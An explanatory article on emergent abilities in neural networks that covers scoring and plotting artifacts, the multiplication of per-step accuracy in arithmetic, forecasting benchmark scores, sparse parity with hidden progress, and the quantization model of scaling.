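# Why some abilities of neural networks appear suddenly

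## What counts as a sudden jump, and the explanations on offer

On some tasks, a neural network's score stays near zero, or at the level of guessing, while the network grows or trains, and then climbs to a high level within a short span. Researchers have reported these sudden jumps in language models (the systems behind chatbots) and in tiny networks that learn only one rule of arithmetic. They call the pattern emergence, breakthrough or phase transition. They disagree about its cause, and in some cases about whether anything sudden happened inside the network.

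### Training, loss and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random. A training program then feeds in a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each round is called a training step, and a training run has thousands or millions of them. The random starting values and the order of the examples are determined by a seed, a number that the experimenter picks. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different networks.

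A language model's examples are text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. The loss is the average penalty. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's attention pattern is the set of earlier tokens it reads from when it processes a given token.

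Low loss on the training text could come from memorisation, so researchers keep some examples out of training and measure loss and accuracy on these held-out examples.

When developers train with more parameters, text or computation, the held-out loss falls along a smooth curve, usually close to L(C) = c/C^γ + h, where C is the amount of computation, h is a floor, and c and γ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. But scores on particular tasks often stay at chance, which is 25% on a test with four options, through several increases in model size, and then rise.

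A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if some of its abilities appear suddenly. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model went from a 3-bit penalty on those tokens to no penalty, its average loss would fall by 0.0003 bits, which is too little to notice. A smooth average is no reason to expect such jumps, however.

### The definition of 2022

Wei and colleagues counted an ability as emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion, did no better than guessing when the prompt contained one worked example. Because scores had stayed flat as models grew, GPT-3's developers suspected the design of the network or its training objective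 and proposed a different architecture. That diagnosis proved wrong when Google scaled its PaLM model, which had the ordinary design, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters and the score rose well above chance. The largest PaLM was trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

All these models are long out of date, but the definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it, with a note that others contest the suddenness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the formal wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly meant both. Taken literally, the definition would include an ability that grew steadily from nothing.

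The word "emergence" is also disputed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects that in complexity science, a system shows emergence when a shorter, higher-level description becomes enough to predict it, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt, and even a steep benchmark curve cannot establish it. The more modest term "jump" means a rise in measured ability that is short compared with the flat stretch before it, whatever its cause. To apply this definition, we have to specify the axis along which we measure the rise and the flat stretch.

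### Size, steps and share of data

Published curves put at least three different quantities on the horizontal axis. If the axis shows model size, each point is a separate network at the end of its training. If it shows training steps, each point is the same network at a different stage of training. If it shows the mixing ratio (the share of training text that comes from one chosen source), each point is again a separate network, usually of the same size.

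A sudden jump in ability during training can produce a sudden jump as model size increases. Suppose every network acquires some skill abruptly, larger networks acquire it at an earlier training step, and all runs stop at the same step. Networks above a certain size will then have the skill, and smaller ones will not. Longer training would lower that size threshold, so the threshold depends partly on when training stopped. Something close to this may happen in practice. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) attributes the better results of larger models to their acquiring discrete skills sooner on average.

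However, a jump during training does not imply a jump with network size, or the reverse. If the training step at which an ability appears varies randomly between runs, the average over many runs can rise gradually with size even though each run jumps. A large network might also learn a task gradually throughout training while a small one never learns it, which produces a jump with size but not with training steps.

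In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) directly demonstrated a threshold for the share of data by mixing made-up biographies into web text. A network of 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they supplied 20% of the tokens. Accuracy stayed near zero even with sixteen times as much training, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. At the original length of training, accuracy began to rise when the share was raised above 30%. A plot of accuracy against training steps at the lower share alone would have been flat, with no sign of a threshold.

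"Size" can also mean either parameters or computation. The two usually grow together within one family of models, so a plot of that family cannot separate their effects, but they can differ between families. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, at similar computation. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both with more than twice as many parameters, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. As they note, a threshold measured in parameters therefore applies only to models built and trained in a particular way.

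### How a plot can steepen a rise

Whether an ability seems to jump can depend on the axis used to plot it. Most plots of ability against size use a logarithmic axis for size, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width. An imaginary score that is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and reaches 100% at 100 billion would be 0.1% at 100 million, 1% at 1 billion and 10% at 10 billion. On an ordinary axis these points form a straight line. On a logarithmic axis they lie almost flat for two tenfold steps and then rise steeply. In general, the slope against ln N is N times the slope against N, so the logarithmic axis magnifies changes at large sizes.

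Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, answered this objection in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He added that a logarithmic axis matches practice because developers enlarge models by multiples (PaLM came in 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). The redrawn plot is the better reply, because developers' habits justify using a logarithmic axis but don't show that a bend would remain on a different one.

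Gaps between model sizes are a bigger problem. The two largest Gopher models in the 2022 data have 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a factor of 39. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, every Gopher model scored at chance except the largest, which scored more than 20 points above it, so the evidence for a jump is a single data point. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look like a discontinuity when there are only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

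Gradual improvement can look sudden when the tested models are far apart in size. The two largest GPT-3 models have 13 and 175 billion parameters. If scores followed a logistic curve in the logarithm of parameter count, with 3% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger, a 30-billion-parameter model would score about 22% and an 80-billion one about 80%. Those intermediate scores would make the rise look gradual, but OpenAI's series had no such models, so the plot would show a sudden jump. A finding of emergence therefore holds only for the model sizes tested, a limitation that *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) acknowledges in its own method.

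Wei grants that a dense enough series of models would probably trace a continuous curve. He argues that even then, nobody could have predicted from the flat part where the rise would begin. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim from "the ability appears all at once" to "the ability is hard to forecast".

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, describes Sun and Wang's re-analysis of denser data from two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it might seem from the number of models, because the analysis pooled many model families. If each family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve will still be gradual.

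### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed at least seven causes.

- A score that gives credit only for a completely right answer can stay at zero while the network steadily improves on the parts of the answer.
- Progress may be slow and hidden. The right internal structure grows all along, but it has almost no effect on the output until it outweighs everything else.
- Some tasks need several separately learned parts at once, and success stays rare until the last part is in place.
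- Training runs vary at random. Near a certain size some seeds succeed and others fail, and a plot with one run per size shows a jump wherever the luck changes.
- Generalisation can come late: in what researchers call grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later does well on unseen ones.
- A network has a limited capacity to store information, and different material competes for it. Rare material gets no room until the network is large enough, or the material common enough, for storing it to lower the loss more than storing something else would.
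- In reinforcement learning, where the network learns from its own rewarded attempts, a problem that it almost never solves provides almost nothing to learn from. Each early success makes the next one likelier, so progress feeds on itself.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same task, and they lead to different expectations for learning an algorithm and learning facts. Addition on a clock face takes one simple algorithm, and a network that has learned it gets every sum right, including sums that weren't in its training data. The birthplaces of 300,000 invented people are separate facts, and storing one doesn't help with the next. This suggests a jump for the algorithm and steady accumulation for the facts, although many unrelated facts could also be learned together. Competition for capacity is the most obvious way this could happen, since facts of the same kind and frequency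 become worth storing at the same point.

### Four tests

To help choose among these causes, researchers can ask whether the jump still appears under a continuous metric, whether it recurs across random seeds, whether an intervention can shift the point at which it occurs, and whether anyone predicted it in advance.

A continuous metric is a score that moves with small changes in the model, such as the probability given to the right answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete whose jumping height grows steadily in training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. If the jump disappears when the metric changes, the scoring rule is enough to explain the shape of the curve. Wei and colleagues ran a version of this test on six tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose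 accuracy was at chance. In at least one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve also had a marked bend. A continuous metric can still rise abruptly, in which case changing the metric does not remove the jump.

Repeating a run with other seeds is expensive, and most published curves show one run per size. Using the same seed for every size does not help, because the starting values it generates for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a large one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the same task and data gave a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden jump with another. A jump that moves or vanishes with the seed may still be real in each run where it occurs, but there is then no fixed size at which the ability appears.

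Interventions give the most direct evidence about causes. An experimenter who thinks a missing component is delaying an ability can supply that component and see whether the ability appears early. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that patching a few attention heads (overwriting their activity while the network runs) produced an ability before it arose in normal training. Changing the training data or the network's size is also an intervention, but a less precise one, since it alters many things at once. Few claims about causes are supported by direct interventions. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues judge that most of them still lack any test for an internal mechanism.

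Prediction is the hardest of the four tests to pass honestly, because an explanation fitted after the event can look as good as a forecast. CSET raised this objection to the smoother metrics, which were devised after the jumps were known. Ruan and colleagues did more than most to avoid this problem. They fitted S-curves to weaker models for four tasks from the 2022 list, published the curves in May 2024, and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held, but their horizontal axis was a composite of scores on other benchmarks, and forecasts from training computation alone were much worse. The forecasts also needed data from some models that already scored slightly above chance. The result is therefore good evidence that these abilities improve along with others, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted, while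 every model still scored at chance, the size at which they would appear.

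## Multi-digit arithmetic and all-or-nothing scoring

Arithmetic became the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger after OpenAI gave GPT-3 ten arithmetic tests in 2020. Each test had 2,000 random problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers or multiplying two two-digit numbers. The prompt included a few worked examples, and an answer earned credit only if it was exactly right, which researchers call exact-match scoring.

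OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper reports that the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of the other arithmetic problems. The largest, with 175 billion, solved all the two-digit additions and 80.2% of the three-digit additions. It scored about 25% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones. The developers also searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Wrong answers often had a missing carry, which suggests that the model was making mistakes in calculation rather than recalling answers from memory.

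Wei and colleagues put arithmetic first among their examples of emergence. They used an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. GPT-3's score stayed near zero until 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA's until 68 billion. They also reported that GPT-3 acquired three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. Scores on longer sums therefore jumped at a larger model size, which is what the scoring rule alone would produce.

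### The chance of getting every step right

Suppose an answer takes L steps, such as one per digit. The chance that all of them are right is the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. If each of these chances is p, the exact-match score is p^L.

| Chance of each step, p | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
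| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A model whose per-step accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 makes four fifths fewer errors, but its score on ten-step problems rises from 0.1% to only 35%. Removing nine tenths of the remaining errors brings p to 0.99 and the score to 90%. The score on L-step problems is p^L, which has slope L·p^(L−1), so with ten steps, one extra percentage point of p adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 9 points when p is 0.99.

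A small test can hide early progress completely. A model with a p = 0.5 chance of getting each step right would score exactly zero on a test of 100 ten-step problems about nine times in ten.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo connected this formula to model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They assumed, for illustration, that the loss on each token of the answer, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of parameters, N. This gives −ln p = (N/c)^(−a), where a and c are positive constants, so the exact-match score is exp(−L·(N/c)^(−a)). As N grows, the score stays near zero, climbs, and levels off near 1, although the loss on each token falls smoothly throughout.

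Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/a), so a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. If a is 0.5, a model must be 100 times larger to get the same score on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore moves the steep part of the curve into the range of sizes that developers test. The steepness of that part depends on a, the rate at which the loss on each token falls.

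### Digits are not independent

Using p^L as the chance of getting all L digits right assumes that every digit is equally hard and that an error on one digit doesn't affect the next. Schaeffer and his colleagues say in a footnote that this is untrue, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves.

The approximation is rough. If GPT-3's 80.2% on three-digit additions came from three equally reliable steps, p would be 0.93. The formula would then give 74% for four digits and 69% for five, but GPT-3 actually scored about 25% and 10%. Each digit must have been harder to get right in a longer sum.

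A model's confidence can also differ widely between digits of the same answer. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, examined multiplication in three small open models. They ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probability it gave to the correct digit. When Llama 2-13B multiplied two five-digit numbers, this average was 0.86 for the first digit and 0.13 for the last. A person would find the last digit far easier, because the last digit of 592 × 392 follows from 2 × 2 = 4, whereas the first digit in general depends on the whole product. The models probably do better on the first digit because rounding, in this example to 600 × 400, usually gives it correctly.

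When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits correctly, the model's confidence in the last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43, even though the last digit can be calculated without them. The earlier digits evidently affected the model's prediction, so correct digits tend to occur together, as do errors. For a given average accuracy per digit, this clustering raises the share of completely correct answers above p^L.

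### Scoring the same answers another way

To see whether the jump would disappear, Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Their score was token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, this distance is roughly L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, it falls from 5 to 1 to 0.1 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99.

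They predicted that edit distance would improve smoothly with model size, and that a large enough test would show small models scoring above zero even on exact match. They also predicted that as answers got longer, exact match would fall geometrically while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. All three predictions held. The evidence for smooth improvement was thin, though, because OpenAI then offered outside users only four sizes of GPT-3, and the two largest differed by a factor of 26. Four points so far apart can't show whether the curve is smooth or has a jump. The finding that small models score above zero is more solid because it doesn't depend on the spacing.

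Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they used the published BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score by dividing the range of the results by the typical difference between models adjacent in size. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump. In Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

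That percentage would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics, because most jumps will appear under a very common metric whatever causes them. Comparing different metrics on the same tasks avoids this problem. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the researchers switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the right answer. The researchers also warned that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics for each and some ten model families, a few combinations will look like jumps through noise alone.

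Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and then reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. In other experiments, they gave credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly, and this group score jumped even though single-image accuracy rose gradually.

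These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every recorded jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors say explicitly that language models may still have some abilities that do appear suddenly.

### Replies to the scoring account

Wei answered that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving 37 partial credit is unhelpful and arbitrary. Koyejo disagreed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that a model that gets most of the digits right is clearly better than one that gets none. Edit distance is somewhat arbitrary, though. It scores 376 and 978 as equally good answers to 100 + 278 because each has one wrong digit, even though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

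Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. For a user who needs correct sums, the model does become useful suddenly, and choosing another metric doesn't change that. But that doesn't show whether anything inside the model changed suddenly.

Wei's other examples bear more directly on the cause. He shows several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit and still rise steeply at the same model size as exact match, in addition to the bend in the loss on phonetic transliteration. On a test of modified arithmetic, the loss was only slightly smoother than the score. He also points to tasks where performance worsens over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. Multiplying per-step accuracies cannot explain that pattern, because p^L rises whenever p does.

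Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete. It does not explain why the intermediate steps improve, and some of the jumps were on classification tasks, which have only one step. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection in Quanta, saying that one-step predictions and continuous metrics can still show discontinuities. Controlled experiments on long addition and on made-up biographies have since produced such jumps.

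### Forecasting benchmark scores

A smooth metric would be most useful if developers could use it to forecast the score they care about. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this was possible. Scores on multiple-choice tests turned out to be hard to forecast for a reason unrelated to the number of steps.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's raw probabilities become a grade on a multiple-choice question. The calculation starts with the probability of the right option among everything the model could write next. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's share. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer, which is then marked right or wrong.

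Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the only other plausible option 0.01. The model answers correctly because the right option is more probable. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06. The probability of the right option has doubled and the loss on it has fallen, but the larger model answers incorrectly. To forecast the grade, a researcher also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

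The researchers measured how much this matters with five model families and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they computed the correlation between training computation and the model's result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer. When they used the right answer's share of the probability among the answer options, the figure dropped to about 40%. It was no higher with the Brier score, and it was lower with accuracy. Other benchmarks followed the same pattern. So the Brier score, the continuous metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, did not make results on individual questions predictable.

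Whole benchmarks are easier to forecast than single questions because the ups and downs of individual questions partly cancel. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). After rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training computation C with −log Q = A/C^α, where A and α are constants for each benchmark.

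This curve has the same shape as the one Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had derived from p^L, with the length of the answer absorbed into A. It also fits tests with only one step, so a good fit is not evidence that the probabilities of getting each step right are being multiplied. Krajewski and colleagues offer no mechanism for the curve.

They tested the formula on models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit it. In one comparison, its mean relative error was about 2%, against 6–7% for the usual method. That method first predicts the loss and then converts it into accuracy, so the errors of the two stages compound. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the formula's errors ranged from 0.6% on an easy science test to 13% on a programming test.

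This is progress on forecasting, but the formula works only after the jump has begun. The researchers fitted only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, and found that extrapolation was reliable only above a threshold of computation that varies by task. When they trained models on a general web collection, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance. Nobody could have used the formula to predict from GPT-3's smaller versions when three-digit addition would appear.

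### Tasks with hundreds of steps

Models can now easily add numbers with a few digits, and the same multiplication of probabilities matters most for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If every step succeeds with probability p and a single error makes the whole task fail, the model completes a task of H steps with probability s when H = ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, a p of 0.9 allows about 7 steps, 0.99 allows about 69 and 0.999 allows about 693. Once p is high, gains that look negligible on a short test multiply the length of task a model can complete.

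They tested this on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. In each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns without an error, although the first step was already easy for much smaller ones.

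The accuracy of each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors at turn 100 when the record was full of wrong totals than when every earlier total was correct. Larger models did better than smaller ones with a long, correct record, but just as badly with one full of errors. Wrong totals in the record did not have this effect on models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. When models had to add up many numbers in one turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the formula, that fivefold difference in length corresponds to 99.99% against 99.95% accuracy per step.

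Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, now show the same gap between partial and complete success that GPT-3 showed in arithmetic. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which covers professional work in business software, agents passed 23–44% of the intermediate checkpoints but completed under 4% of the tasks. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no success until agents passed far more of the checkpoints.

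Yet p^L can greatly underestimate how often agents succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on single jobs and on chains of 20 dependent jobs. Multiplying the single-job success rates predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, excluding chains that no model could pass. The researchers think this is likely because the grading of a chain did not check every intermediate job, and because a model that handles the early jobs in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too.

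An error also need not cause failure if the agent notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model in which each step may introduce an error, which may later cause failure unless the agent repairs it first. Over long runs, the chance of avoiding failure depends mainly on the repair rate. An agent that gets better at catching mistakes could therefore complete much longer tasks, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

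### Why each step improves

The scoring account takes a rise in p as given, and for GPT-3 that rise was large. If a three-digit addition counts as three equally difficult steps, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of below 10% implies a p below 0.46, while the 175-billion-parameter model's 80.2% implies a p of about 0.93. The loss per digit, −ln p, must therefore have fallen at least tenfold while the number of parameters rose thirteenfold. These estimates are rough because they assume that the steps are independent. Still, exact match exaggerated an improvement that was already large, though we can't tell how gradual it was because the two model sizes are so far apart.

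Size alone does not determine p either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four more recent open models on simple addition. One with only 7 billion parameters scored 99%, and the others scored between 98.5% and 100%. The paper also found separate pathways inside the networks for different digit positions, which gives some support to treating the digits as separate steps.

Models can also add more accurately when they write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained versions of LaMDA to do this for eight-digit additions. The technique began to help at 40 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. Writing out the steps makes the answer longer, which raises L, so the gain must come from a higher p. The value of p rises because each written step is much easier than producing the answer in one go.

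All-or-nothing scoring also affects tests of algorithms and tests of facts differently. A long sum repeats one procedure many times, and a single slip ruins the answer, so the exact-match score stays near zero until the procedure is almost perfect. A question about someone's birthplace needs only one fact, so a model that knows 30% of the birthplaces will score about 30%, and the scoring hides almost none of its gradual progress. A sudden rise on a test of separate facts therefore needs another explanation. For arithmetic, p^L (the accuracy per digit raised to the number of digits) explains the long flat stretch, but how a network goes from unreliable digits to nearly perfect ones is still an open question.

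## Sparse parity, hidden progress and skills learned one at a time

The ability to add long numbers seems to appear suddenly partly because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. That explanation can't apply to sparse parity, because the answer is a single bit. The input is a random string of n bits, of which only k matter, and the network must compute whether an odd number of those k bits are ones. The training data consists of strings and their correct answers, with no indication of which bits matter.

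With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of three bits. A network that has found two of the three correct bits can still only guess, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it reverses the answer. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric doesn't show this partial progress either, since the best probability the network can give to the right answer is 50%. In general, the parity of any wrong set of bits matches the correct answer exactly half the time, however many of its bits are right.

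Sparse parity is hard because of the computation it requires, not the number of examples. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 20 examples the expected number left is about 0.01. But a method that learns only from noisy averages over examples, as gradient training roughly does, needs a number of averages that grows as n^k.

### Progress during the flat stretch

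Small networks can learn the task anyway. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, with two to four bits that mattered. With a suitable learning rate (the size of each parameter change), every kind solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random trials. For almost all of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The exceptions were two wide networks whose neurons computed a polynomial instead of the usual simpler function. Their error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

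Training does not seem to find the right bits by random search. A random search would have the same small chance of success at each step, so the most likely finishing time would be the very first step, yet in a million trials no run finished near the start. The starting weights largely determined when the error would drop, and a different stream of examples made little difference. If training were a random search, a wide network would also amount to many searches in parallel and should finish proportionally sooner, but on the task with 40 bits and k = 3, adding neurons soon stopped helping.

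Throughout the plateau in the error, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing, in a way that distinguished these runs from runs trained on random answers. Training was steadily strengthening the weights on the relevant bits long before they were large enough to affect the output.

The gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, can favour the weights on the relevant bits even when knowing only some of those bits doesn't improve the predictions. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the correct answer is the product of the k relevant bits. Suppose a neuron adds up all the bits with equal weights and passes the sum on only if it is positive. The first change to the weight on bit i is proportional to the average of (correct answer × bit i) over the inputs with a positive sum. Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit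 cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the sum is positive correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights change more.

With n = 41 and k = 2, that push is 39 times as strong as the push on an irrelevant weight. With k = 4, it is only 1/39 as strong as with k = 2, and training must average over more than a thousand times as many examples to detect it.

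Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn parities in this way, but their proof assumes that k is even, the starting weights are specially chosen and the batches are very large. In their experiments, training also worked with one example per step, which the proof does not cover. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, they proved that when k is at least 3 and n is large, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of training.

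### Why two multiplied weights give a plateau

The same shape appears in a model with only two weights. Suppose a network already has a component g that computes the right parity, and the signal from g passes through weights a and b, so that the output is a·b·g. Let S be the target value of the product ab, and let p be the skill's frequency, meaning the share of training examples that need it. The loss is ½p(S − ab)², and gradient training changes the weights at the rates

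da/dt = p·b·(S − ab) and db/dt = p·a·(S − ab).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one, so while both are small, both barely move. If they start equal, their product c = a² changes at the rate 2a·da/dt, which gives

dc/dt = 2pc(S − c).

The solution is an S-shaped curve, c(t) = S / (1 + (S/c₀ − 1)·e^(−2pSt)), where c₀ is the starting value. It reaches half of S at t = ln(S/c₀ − 1)/(2pS). With p = S = 1, the curve reaches this halfway point at t = 3.45 if c₀ = 0.001 and at t = 6.9 if c₀ = 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% of S takes 2.2 units of time in both cases. A smaller starting value delays the rise without slowing it, so the jump looks sharper.

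Progress is hidden here as well. By t = 1.16, c grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but the loss falls only from 0.499 to 0.490. On a logarithmic scale, c rises in an almost straight line throughout the period when the loss is nearly flat.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a model that has a single weight θ. In that model, θ follows dθ/dt = p(S − θ), so it rises fastest at the start and reaches half its target at t = 0.69. The plateau in the two-weight model therefore comes from multiplying the weights, and would appear whatever g computed.

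In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) gave each skill its own pair of weights and compared this simple model with a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons. The network had to learn five parity tasks of unequal frequency and discover which bits mattered. The model had the parities built in, so they added a constant to slow it down. When they fitted this constant to a network trained on one task, it came to a factor of 22. With no further fitting, the model then predicted when the network would learn each of the five tasks. Because p multiplies t in the solution, a skill that is ten times rarer appears ten times later in the model.

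This is a real prediction, since the later skills were not used in the fit. But the factor of 22 stands in for the search for the relevant bits, which is the hard part of sparse parity. The two-weight model assumes that a faint but correct component already exists, and explains only how it takes over.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

When skills arrive suddenly but at different times, average performance can still improve smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 500 parity tasks in one dataset. Each input had 100 task bits, plus control bits that indicated the task and therefore which three task bits mattered. The frequency of the k-th task was proportional to k^(−1.4). The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different point for each task, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. This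 held when loss was plotted against training steps, training examples or parameters, although the curves for parameters were noisier.

They proposed that language models learn in the same way. On this hypothesis, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. They call each one a quantum (plural quanta), whether it is a single fact or an algorithm. They assume that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the share of tokens needing the k-th quantum, p_k, is proportional to k^(−(α+1)) for some positive α.

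The smooth curve follows from these assumptions. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the token's loss falls from b to a when the network learns that quantum. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, the loss above the floor a is (b − a) times the total frequency of the remaining quanta. That total is roughly proportional to the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α, so the excess loss falls as n^(−α).

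To turn this into a law about scale, one has to say how many quanta a given effort buys:

- If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).
- If every quantum needs τ examples, the last one learned from D examples satisfies D·p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).
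- If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, training steps have the same exponent as data.

With α = 0.4, as in the parity experiment, ten times as many parameters would divide the excess loss by 2.5, and ten times as much data would divide it by 1.9.

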